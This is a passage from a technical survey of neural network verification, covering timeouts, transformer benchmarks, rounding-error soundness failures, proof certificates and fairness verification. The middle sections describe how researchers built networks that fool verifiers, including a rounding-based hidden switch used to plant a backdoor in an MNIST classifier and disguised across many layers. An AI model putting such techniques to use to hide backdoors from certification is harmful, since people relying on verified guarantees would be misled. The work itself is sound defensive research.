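Timeouts were less common at 8/255 than at 2/255, although a larger radius normally makes a proof harder. The two radii were tested on different networks, each trained for its own radius. Training for 8/255 probably requires more weight on the interval bound, which makes the network less accurate and easier to verify. Radius therefore predicts verification time well only when the network stays the same.

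Timeouts can also change which network looks better. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network has a lower verified accuracy than the standard one, 60.28% compared with 66.04%. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The wide network's lower score may be partly due to the time limit.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of machine time in total. Kaulen argues that verification has become a major bottleneck for research on certified training, because better networks are of limited use if nobody can prove their guarantees in a reasonable time.

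### How far verification reaches for transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input. A ReLU becomes linear once its state is known, but a product of two unknown values stays nonlinear however often the verifier divides their ranges. The verifier also has to bound attention's softmax function, which involves exponentials and a division.

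The 2026 competition included 200 robustness queries about two vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had to make the networks very small, with two or three layers, three attention heads per layer and at most 76,000 parameters. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed values after training. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

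α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the 200 queries, with a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds. Vibecheck proved 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. The queries excluded images for which an attack succeeded and images that a basic bounding method could verify.

ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received the highest score on this benchmark because it reported proofs for all 200. That result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark contains few if any known counterexamples, so its designers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries, compared with 80% for α,β-CROWN.

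For text, the competition's safeNLP benchmark requires verifying only a small classifier, not the much larger language model that supplies its input. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The classifier, a network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, then classifies the list. One version of the classifier detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and another handles medical questions.

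To create the queries, the designers generated sentences with the same meaning as an original, for example by changing characters or rewording it. They converted the sentences to lists of numbers and computed the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks whether the small network gives every point in the box the expected label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 1,080 queries within the 20-second limit, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662.

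The method is fast because it leaves the transformer out of the query, so a proof covers only the small classifier and does not cover how the transformer responds to a change in the text. If a user phrases the question in a way the designers did not generate, Sentence-BERT may place it outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply. A counterexample may be an embedding that no real sentence produces.

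## What does a proof establish, and when can it be wrong?

A proof can be correct even though its query leaves out changes the user cares about, as with safeNLP, and no solver can detect that omission. An UNSAT verdict can also be false if rounding errors or a programming mistake hide a counterexample. Better tools can prevent false verdicts.

### Rounding errors

Proofs that verifiers are sound assume exact real numbers, but most verifiers calculate in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision rounds the result of every operation to 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. The error can depend on the order of the operations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20. Working from left to right gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the rounded value of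 10^20. Subtracting 10^20 before adding 2020 gives 2020.

In Reluplex, each pivot rounds the coefficients of the equations it rewrites, so after thousands of pivots the tableau may no longer match the query. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded 10^-6. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

A small error matters most when the smallest margin is close to zero. For the example network from the earlier sections, the smallest margin within radius δ of x0 = (0.6, 0.2) is 0.35 − 2δ. At δ = 0.175 − 10^-9, that margin is only 2 × 10^-9, and an error slightly larger than this in either score could reverse the comparison.

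### Inputs that a verifier gets wrong

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases deliberately. They attacked MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness around it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an input in the region where the margin is almost zero.
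3. Make random changes of up to 2 × 10^-7 to that input, run the real network each time, and keep the changes that lower the margin.

The attack succeeds if the label changes inside the region that MIPVerify has verified as safe. Jia and Rinard tried it on 32 images from MNIST, with an L∞ radius of 0.1, and 32 from CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255. They ran each network with five implementations of its convolutional layers, all available in PyTorch.

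| Implementation | False proofs, MNIST (of 32) | False proofs, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The total is 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82. Jia and Rinard chose the brightness of each image to bring the margin close to zero, so these numbers do not estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images.

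Incomplete verifiers are harder to attack this way because their loose bounds leave some margin for error. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network specifically to make CROWN's proof wrong. One score is a constant 10^-7, and the other comes from a ReLU whose input has a maximum of exactly 0 in the region. CROWN proves that the ReLU is never active and that the label therefore cannot change. When the network runs on a real machine, rounding pushes the ReLU's output above 10^-7 and the label changes. The attack worked with all five implementations.

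Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary to allow for numerical error, such as 0.1 when 0.09999 would do, does not guarantee robustness even at the smaller radius, because the error has no known limit and an attacker who designs the network can magnify it.

### A network with a hidden switch

Zombori and colleagues used rounding to hide a large change in behaviour. Their network has one input between 0 and 1, and its label depends on a ReLU that computes

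max(0, ω·B − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge number, such as 10^17, and B is the output of an earlier ReLU. For inputs up to 0.5, B is 1, so the result should be 1. For almost all larger inputs it is 0. But double precision cannot distinguish 10^17 + 1 from 10^17. If the solver adds the 1 before it cancels the two large terms, the 1 disappears and the ReLU seems to be inactive everywhere. The real network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer.

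The researchers tried 500 values for the slope of B and 17 values of ω. For all 8,500 combinations, MIPVerify wrongly reported that the label never changes, whether it used Gurobi or either of two other solvers.

They then used the switch to give an MNIST classifier a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's behaviour. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise report. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests never activate the backdoor. At an L∞ radius of 0.1, an attacker can activate it for every image, so the network is not robust for any of them. MIPVerify reported possible errors for only 4.38% of the test images, the same as without the backdoor.

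A weight of 10^17 would be easy to notice, but an attacker can spread it over many layers. With 50 extra layers, the weights need to average only about 2. MIPVerify missed the switch in most of these disguised networks at the smallest ω tested and in all of them at larger values.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its size, so that the two large terms no longer cancel. In about half of the cases, the switch then stays off and the backdoor is harmless. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. When they tested a network whose backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The change did not affect accuracy. However, the defence is specific to this attack, and the researchers expect that others are possible.

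### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

A verifier using exact arithmetic would catch this switch, but an attacker could reverse the trick. If the deployed program adds the 1 first, the ReLU outputs 0 on the machine and 1 in the proof. An attacker can therefore design a network that behaves well in exact arithmetic but gives wrong labels on one type of chip or with one order of addition. A verifier that is sound for the exact network will certify it.

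To rule this out, a verifier has to cover the arithmetic of the deployed program. Zombori and colleagues point out that a program that adds numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, and that there can be exponentially many orders. A proof would have to hold for all of them.

Jia and Rinard discuss three remedies:

- **Exact solvers** use fractions instead of rounded numbers. They are likely to be slow on large networks, and the result applies only if the deployed network also calculates exactly. In 2020, Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that did.
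- **Directed rounding** rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Some incomplete verifiers already use it to cover the network's rounding errors as well as their own. The bounds assume a particular way of running the network, so switching to the Winograd method or to lower precision can invalidate the proof.
- **Quantised networks** restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed numbers. Suppose every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the rounding error is always below 0.005. Rounding to the nearest multiple then removes the error completely, and the verifier and the deployed network agree. Researchers have studied how to train and verify such networks less than they have for ordinary ones.

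Even a counterexample's validity can depend on the software used to run the network. The competition used to accept counterexamples that violated the input limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues explain. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran every network with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but a counterexample for which the network's top two scores are nearly tied may still fail on another machine.

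### Bugs and planted counterexamples

Verifiers are large programs and contain ordinary bugs too. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every query about a set of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of the proofs. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built the benchmark of planted counterexamples that later appeared in the competition. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs by a tiny margin and to classify correctly everything that an attack could find nearby. They then attacked each region again, far more intensively, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that no attack had found. They also included queries without planted counterexamples, so that a developer could not assume that every answer was SAT.

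α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when they split on ReLUs, each claimed ten false proofs, all for networks with average pooling. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed 29, for vision transformers and a network with a different activation function. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou claimed none, although neither could run the transformers.

The pooling errors came from a software package that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. An average pooling layer slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The package computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without a warning, when the windows overlapped. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is correct if they use the same code. The package's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, but its developers suspect the way it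 works with Gurobi.

A verifier that shows no errors on SoundnessBench may still be unsound. The tools left most of the 206 queries undecided, and a timeout cannot reveal a bug. The networks also have at most 75 inputs, so they may not trigger errors that occur only at larger sizes.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record why each branch of its search is safe. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this certificate as a tree in which each internal node is a split and each leaf holds a list of numbers showing that the linear constraints there contradict one another.

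The example network at δ = 0.16 needs only one split. In that region, x1 is at least 0.44 and x2 is at most 0.36, so x1 − x2 is at least 0.08 and h1 is active. The certificate states this as a lemma and has two leaves:

- If h2 is inactive, a violation requires x1 − x2 ≤ 0.05. Adding the bounds x1 ≥ 0.44 and −x2 ≥ −0.36 gives x1 − x2 ≥ 0.08, which is a contradiction.
- If h2 is active, a violation requires 2·x2 ≥ 0.95. Multiplying the bound x2 ≤ 0.36 by 2 gives 2·x2 ≤ 0.72, which is also a contradiction.

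The certificate needs to store only the multipliers, which here are 1 and 1 for the bounds in the first leaf and 2 for the bound in the second. Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another. The checker multiplies, adds and confirms the contradiction. It also confirms that the leaves cover both states of h2.

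The solver can use floating point to find the multipliers, because a wrong certificate fails the check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as fractions, so the checker can use exact arithmetic and nobody has to trust the solver.

Checking one leaf takes little time. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The number of leaves is a bigger problem than the time per leaf. A proof with 570 splits, the average for one of the ACAS Xu properties in 2017, has 571 leaves. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the size of a proof can be exponential in the number of neurons and that storing it may take a lot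 of memory even for a small network.

The checker can also have bugs. Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). But a checker is much simpler than a verifier, so researchers can prove its code correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that this work produced the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and calls for extending the approach to more solvers. Each checker works only on proofs from the verifier it was made for. A checked proof still applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed program.

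### A certifier with verified code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) proved a whole certifier correct instead of checking its answers one by one. Proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, so they chose a method far simpler than branch and bound.

The method uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how fast a margin can change as the input moves. If the margin at x0 is greater than L·δ, it stays positive within L2 distance δ of x0. To calculate L, the certifier finds the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a distance, then multiplies these factors together. ReLUs never increase a distance, so L needs no factor for them.

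In the example network, the first layer stretches distances by a factor of √2 and taking the difference between the two scores contributes another factor of √2, so L is 2. The margin at x0 is 0.35, so the network is provably robust for any L2 radius below 0.35/2 = 0.175. The true limit is about 0.247. The bound usually gets looser with every layer, so the method works best on networks trained to keep L small.

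The certifier calculates L once per network. Each new input then takes only a few comparisons, so the certifier can check inputs while the system is in use. If the margin is too small, the system can reject the network's answer or ask a person.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and used exact fractions. They also found three faults in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, which used the same approach without verified code:

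- It could calculate far too small a value of L for networks with small weights.
- It certified any input for which all the scores were equal, at any radius.
- Rounding could make L equal to 0 if the weights were extremely small.

Tobler and colleagues exploited the first fault by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network while doubling those in the next. This hardly changes the true rate at which the scores can vary. The earlier certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

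The verified certifier's guarantee applies to the scores that the network would produce in exact arithmetic. If the deployed network calculates them in floating point, its scores may differ slightly, a limitation the certifier's developers acknowledge.

### True proofs that cover too little

Even if the verdict is true and the deployed network matches the verified one, the expected label may be wrong. Jia and Rinard follow the standard definition and use the network's output at x0 as the expected label. Zombori et al. and Zhou et al. use the label in the data, which is safer if that label is right.

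The region may also leave out changes that are common in practice. Rotating a digit by 5 degrees shifts points that are 10 pixels from the centre by almost a pixel. Along the edge of a stroke, this can turn a black pixel almost white, a change of nearly 1 under L∞. A typical MNIST proof covers changes of at most 0.1, so it includes faint noise in all 784 pixels but not this rotation.

Enlarging the ball does not help, because large balls around images with different labels overlap. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the grey image with every pixel at 0.5. A network can give that grey image only one label, so it cannot classify both a 1 and a 7 correctly and be robust around both at that radius. More generally, if two images with different correct labels are a distance D apart, no network can classify both correctly and be robust around both at a radius of D/2 or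 more.

A better query for rotation would have the angle as its unknown. For each short range of angles, an engineer can calculate a box that contains all the rotated images. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's format allows a property to cover several such boxes. Each box also contains images that no rotation produces, so some counterexamples may be irrelevant.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that the usual definitions of robustness are flawed and that efforts to certify it are "necessarily futile". In one example, a classifier with a single input labels all five of its training points correctly and changes its label at about 0.695. One training point is 0.7, so the classifier is not robust there at a radius of 0.01. Every classifier that uses more than one label is not robust near such a boundary, including the ACAS Xu networks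 near the boundary between two advisories.

This rules out a guarantee for every possible input, but individual inputs can still be certified, and a certifier that checks each input during use can leave those near a decision boundary uncertified. Small balls are also useful because people rarely disagree about the correct label within them. Changing every pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 doesn't change the correct label, so it is a fault if the network's prediction flips, even if the user cares more about robustness to rotation. A proof also covers every attack within the ball, including those not yet invented.

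A proof about small changes in brightness gives no guarantee for rotation, blur or poor lighting. A network trained for certification may handle these conditions better or worse than an ordinary one, and only tests with such images can show which.

Izza and Marques-Silva still see a use for robustness tools in explaining a network's decisions. De Palma and Urban built FaVeX for this task, which is to find a small set of inputs that, when fixed, guarantee the label whatever values the other inputs take.

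## Why does a fairness query need two inputs and two copies of the network?

A robustness proof covers the neighbourhood of one known input. To rule out discrimination in a network that approves loans, an engineer needs a guarantee about every pair of similar applicants, without knowing who will apply. The solver therefore has to search over both applicants at once.

### From one unknown input to two

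A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not affect a decision. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) calls a network individually fair if it always gives the same label to two people who differ only in protected attributes. Group fairness, the main alternative, compares average outcomes between groups, which can hide unfair treatment of individuals. Suppose a network rejects ten men and ten women, each of whom it would accept if only their sex were different. Men and women can then have the same approval rate, although the network has treated 20 people unfairly.

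Global robustness also involves two unknown inputs, but it compares their scores instead of their labels. With D as the set of all allowed inputs, the three properties are:

- **Local robustness at x0:** for every x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x0).
- **Individual fairness:** for every x and x′ in D: x and x′ differ only in protected attributes ⇒ N(x) = N(x′).
- **Global robustness:** for every x and x′ in D: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ ⇒ for every label ℓ: |score(x, ℓ) − score(x′, ℓ)| < ε.

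Only in a local robustness query is the label, N(x0), a constant. In the other two properties, both outputs depend on unknown inputs, so the query has to include a copy of the network for each input.

The example network from the earlier sections shows why local proofs cannot replace this search. Its ReLUs are h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). Label A's score is h1, and label B's is h2 + 0.05. Now let x2 be a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1. At (0.5, 0), A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.05, so the label is A. At (0.5, 1), A scores 0 and B scores 0.55, so the label is B. These two people differ only in the protected attribute but get different labels.

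Yet the network is locally robust at both points for an L∞ radius of 0.2. The two neighbourhoods do not overlap, because the points' x2 values differ by 1. A radius of 1 would include both values of x2, but it would also let x1 take any value, and the label should be allowed to change with x1.

A hyperproperty is a property that compares two or more runs of a program. No single run can violate it, so a counterexample has to be a pair of inputs.

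### The product network

Most verifiers accept one network and one input. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, meet this requirement with a product network, which places two copies of the original side by side and joins their inputs into one longer list. If a layer has weights W and biases b, the corresponding layer of the product network has

```
weights:  | W  0 |      biases:  | b |
          | 0  W |               | b |
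```

This arrangement is called block-diagonal. For the example network, the first layer becomes:

| | x1 | x2 | x1′ | x2′ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| z1′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| z2′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The zeros keep the copies from affecting each other. Only the constraints on the inputs and outputs connect them. In the example, the input constraints are x1′ = x1 and x2′ ≠ x2.

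For networks that make yes-or-no decisions, Khedr and Shoukry add a final output. Each decision is 0 or 1, and the output is the absolute difference between the decisions for the two people, which is 1 exactly when the network treats them differently. Since |a| = max(0, a) + max(0, −a), the absolute value needs only two more ReLUs, and fairness becomes an ordinary property of the product network.

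Some verifiers accept only a separate range for each input, so they cannot take the constraint x1′ = x1. The engineer can instead feed the same x1 into both copies, which leaves x1, x2 and x2′ as the unknowns. If the property allows x1′ to differ from x1 by up to δ, the engineer can replace x1′ with x1 + d, where d lies between −δ and δ.

With two labels, the output condition is that the first person gets A and the second gets B. The opposite case is the same pair in reverse order, so it needs no separate check. With more labels, the winning label in each copy isn't known in advance, so Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, run a separate query for each label that the first copy might give.

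### Two sources of extra cost

According to Katz and colleagues, global robustness is much harder to prove than local robustness because the solver has twice as many ReLUs to handle and the inputs range over a large domain, which leaves more of those ReLUs unstable.

If each copy has u unstable ReLUs, it has up to 2^u combinations of ReLU states. These counts multiply, so the pair has up to 2^(2u). For an ACAS Xu network with all 300 ReLUs unstable, the maximum rises from about 2 × 10^90 for one copy to about 4 × 10^180 for two.

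The example network separates the effects.

| Query | ReLUs | Unstable | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, within 0.05 of (0.6, 0.2) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two copies, both inputs within 0.05 of (0.6, 0.2) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| One copy, x1 and x2 anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two copies, all inputs anywhere from 0 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Two copies, x2 = 0 and x2′ = 1, x1 anywhere from 0 to 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

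In a small region, the second copy adds equations but no cases. Over the whole domain, both z1 and z2 range from −1 to 1, so all four ReLUs are unstable and the second copy squares the number of cases.

The last row relies on x2 having only two possible values. With x2 = 0, z1 is x1 and z2 is x1 − 1, so h1 = x1 and h2 = 0 throughout the domain. With x2′ = 1, h1′ = 0 and h2′ = x1. The first person's scores are x1 for A and 0.05 for B, and the second person's are 0 and x1 + 0.05. The network therefore treats the two people differently for every x1 above 0.05, and the solver can prove this without splitting.

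Listing the values of a protected attribute is practical when there are few of them. Five categories of race give ten pairs to check, and adding two categories of sex gives 45. In a real network, fixing these values rarely determines whether every ReLU is active or inactive, because income, working hours and the other unprotected attributes still vary over their full ranges.

### Whether Reluplex can verify fairness

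Biswas and Rajan overstate the limits of local robustness methods, such as Reluplex, when they write that these methods cannot verify individual fairness. In the original Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues had already described how to encode two side-by-side copies of a network and used the encoding to prove global robustness. Individual fairness has simpler input constraints, since most of them are equalities, and a solver can handle the condition x2′ ≠ x2 by checking each pair of values.

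Reluplex was so slow that Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only on small networks. In their companion paper, they put the limit at a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for local robustness. The 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan studied have between 10 and 318 neurons, so the larger ones were far too large for a global proof with Reluplex in 2017.

Biswas and Rajan also tried DNNV, a program that gives access to several verifiers, including Reluplex and Marabou. DNNV accepted only queries with a single network input. The product network meets this format restriction by joining the two inputs into one. Athavale and colleagues later used Marabou directly to check two-copy queries.

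### How Fairify makes the query smaller

Fairify, the tool that Biswas and Rajan built, reduces both sources of cost before it calls a general-purpose solver, Z3. It divides the domain into regions and removes ReLUs that have no effect within a region:

1. Fairify divides the range of every attribute that is wider than a chosen maximum, then combines the parts into regions.
2. In each region, it calculates bounds for every ReLU. It deletes the ReLUs that are always inactive and replaces those that are always active with linear equations.
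3. Z3 searches for an unfair pair using two copies of the reduced network, with a limit of 100 seconds.
4. If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify deletes more ReLUs and gives Z3 another 100 seconds.

The deletions in step 2 are sound because they do not change the network's output anywhere in the region. In step 4, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and deletes ReLUs that are inactive on all of them and whose magnitude is small compared with those of the active ones. A deleted ReLU could still be active on an untested input, so a proof after step 4 applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead of the original, and found no loss of accuracy from the deletions.

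The test networks came from the data-science site Kaggle and earlier research. They use three well-known datasets to predict different outcomes: Bank Marketing, whether a client will open a term deposit; German Credit, credit risk; and Adult Census, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the main experiment, Fairify divided the three domains into 510, 201 and 16,000 regions respectively.

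Z3 on its own decided only one of the 25 networks, with a limit of 30 hours each. Dividing the domain without deleting ReLUs did not help. With both steps, Fairify decided 19 networks in 30 minutes each. Biswas and Rajan then gave Fairify an hour and smaller regions for the other six, and it decided three.

The share of neurons that step 2 removed varied widely between networks, averaging 96% in one Bank Marketing network but only 11% in an Adult Census network on which Fairify never reached a verdict.

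### What Fairify's results cover

All 22 verdicts were counterexamples. A single unfair pair in one region refutes fairness, whereas a proof requires an UNSAT answer for every region. Fairify did not prove any of the 25 networks fair over its whole domain.

The results for individual regions are more informative. Fairify finished all 201 regions for one German Credit network and found unfair pairs in only two of them. For another network trained on the same data, it found them in 195. An engineer could use these results to decide where to collect more data or retrain. But the number of unfair regions doesn't show how many people are affected, since some regions may contain thousands of likely applicants and others none.

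For Adult Census, Fairify covered less than 5% of the regions for every network in the main experiment. One network took an average of 64 seconds per region. At that rate, checking all 16,000 regions would take about 12 days, and some of the checks would still time out.

The domain also contains people who are unlikely to exist. One of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to Biswas and Rajan, differ only in race. The solver can combine any values within the attributes' ranges, even a marital status and a family relationship that contradict each other. An engineer can exclude some of these cases with targeted fairness, which limits the query to a chosen group, such as people with at least a high-school education who work in sales. This also shrinks the domain, so more ReLUs are stable.

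Dividing the domain can put the two members of a pair in different regions, and a solver that checks each region separately will never compare them. This risk does not arise for local robustness. Fairify avoids it for attributes that the property allows to differ slightly, by leaving their ranges whole, but the published algorithm makes no such exception for protected attributes. If it divided age into ten-year bands, for example, it would never compare a 30-year-old with a 60-year-old. The 22 counterexamples would still be valid, but a proof of fairness could be wrong.

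### When one copy is enough

If the engineer chooses one person in advance, that person's label is a constant again. If the property compares this person only with people who differ only in the protected attribute, the engineer doesn't need a solver. They can run the network once for each possible value of that attribute and compare the labels.

A solver becomes useful when the other attributes may also vary slightly. The query is then an ordinary local one, in which the protected attribute can take any of its values and each other attribute stays within a small range. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, FairNNV. It is part of the latest version of NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 competition. FairNNV calculates the set of outputs the network can produce over a continuous region of inputs. It can certify that a prediction stays the same when protected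 attributes change, or that similar people receive similar outcomes. Its Verified Fairness score is the share of inputs for which it can certify the property.

Such a certificate can support a decision about one applicant, but a high share of certified applicants does not imply fairness for applicants outside the sample. Khedr and Shoukry compared local and global guarantees on Adult Census data. The local figures come from searches around the training data. The global figures are the share of regions with no counterexample, with one region for each combination of categorical attribute values. The tolerance is the largest difference allowed in each numerical attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1.

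| Tolerance | Certified globally | Certified locally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6.56% | 89.25% |
| 0.03 | 65.98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6.40% | 81.42% |
| 0.07 | 57.39% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 66.35% | 99.95% |

At tolerances of 0.03 and 0.07, the search found no violation near the training data, but more than a third of the regions contained an unfair pair. The size of this gap means little because the two columns count different things.

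The rows are not comparable with one another either. An unfair pair at a tolerance of 0.02 is also unfair at 0.03, so for a fixed network the certified share cannot rise as the tolerance grows. Here it rises from 6.56% to 65.98%, so the rows probably come from separately trained networks.

### Training for fairness

Khedr and Shoukry also use the product network during training. They calculate an upper bound on how far the scores of two people can differ and add it, with a small weight, to the ordinary training error. This resembles certified training for robustness, except that the bound covers pairs of inputs from the whole domain.

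The tests used small networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 ReLUs. Two of the datasets are new here: COMPAS, for predicting criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and Law School, for predicting whether students will pass the bar exam. The table gives the results for people who differ only in a protected attribute.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, fair training | Regions certified, ordinary | Regions certified, fair |
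|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
| German Credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100.00% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

The share of certified regions at least doubled on every dataset, while accuracy fell by two to three percentage points. On COMPAS, a complete verifier found no unfair pair in any region.

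The training bound is cruder than the property because Khedr and Shoukry drop the condition that the two people be similar, which makes the bound easy to calculate. The bound therefore covers the difference in score between any two people in the domain. They prove that the network is fair if the bound reaches zero, but this can happen only if the network gives everyone the same score, which would make it useless. In practice, training stops well before that point, and the verifier checks the actual property afterwards.

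The pressure towards uniform answers may still have an effect. Khedr and Shoukry report the share of positive decisions because a network that answers "no" to everyone is perfectly fair by this definition. On the Law School data, that share fell from 21.51% to 9.10% when they also allowed small differences in the numerical attributes.

Another way to satisfy the definition is to remove the protected attribute from the network's inputs. Two people who differ only in that attribute then have identical inputs and always get the same label. Khedr and Shoukry point out that this does not end discrimination, because other attributes often predict the missing one. If postcode predicts race, for example, the network's labels can still differ by race even when the network is proven individually fair.

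### Why tolerances cause trouble

A fairness query that requires an exact match on all unprotected attributes would not cover two applicants who differ in race and whose incomes differ by one dollar. Biswas and Rajan therefore define a stricter version that allows each unprotected attribute to differ by a small amount, such as five years for age.

However, almost every useful network fails this version. Suppose a network uses only the score x1 and approves everyone above 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.01, an applicant from one group with x1 = 0.505 and an applicant from the other with x1 = 0.495 count as similar, but the network approves only the first. It therefore violates the property even though the protected attribute has no influence on its decisions.

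The same happens wherever a tolerated change can cross the boundary between two labels. Let p and q be two similar people with the same protected attribute, where p is labelled A and q is labelled B. Let p′ be identical to p except for the protected attribute. If p′ is labelled B, it forms an unfair pair with p. If it is labelled A, it forms one with q, and if it gets a third label, it forms one with each of them.

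Biswas and Rajan ran two sets of queries with tolerances on their 25 networks. Fairify decided 21 networks in one set and 22 in the other, and found a counterexample for each of them. The argument implies that any network whose answer depends on an attribute with a tolerance will have a counterexample, so these counterexamples are weak evidence of discrimination.

Global robustness avoids the difficulty because it compares scores, which can change gradually even where the label changes. In the example network, changing each input by at most δ changes z1 and z2 by at most 2δ each. A ReLU never increases a difference, so neither score can change by more than 2δ. For δ = 0.1, the network is globally robust for any ε above 0.2, even though its label changes within the domain. But two people with nearly equal scores can still receive opposite decisions.

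### Comparing only confident decisions

Athavale and colleagues keep the comparison of labels but ignore decisions in which the network has little confidence. Their property is

for every x and x′ in D: x and x′ are similar, and the confidence at x is above κ ⇒ N(x) = N(x′).

The softmax function turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The confidence is the largest of these numbers, and κ is the threshold. Near a boundary the two highest scores are almost equal, so with two labels the confidence is close to 0.5 and the property allows the label to change.

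With two labels, if the winner's score exceeds the other's by a margin m, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A confidence threshold of 0.75 requires a margin above ln 3, or about 1.10, and a threshold of 0.9 requires about 2.20. Either threshold can be given to a solver as a linear constraint on the scores.

More labels require an approximation, because the solver works with linear pieces. Athavale and colleagues approximate the curve 1/(1 + e^(−m)), known as the sigmoid function, with 35 line segments and replace a sum over the rival labels with a maximum. Apart from a small error due to the line segments, their confidence can be too low by up to

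(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)²

for n labels. The error is 0 for two labels, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. For ten labels it would be 0.5, which would make the method useless on a digit classifier. Athavale and colleagues accordingly limit the method to networks with two to five labels.

They extended Marabou to check the property and tested the extended solver on four networks with at most 50 neurons each. The table gives the results for fairness.

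| Dataset | Protected attribute | Threshold | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | UNSAT | 10 seconds |
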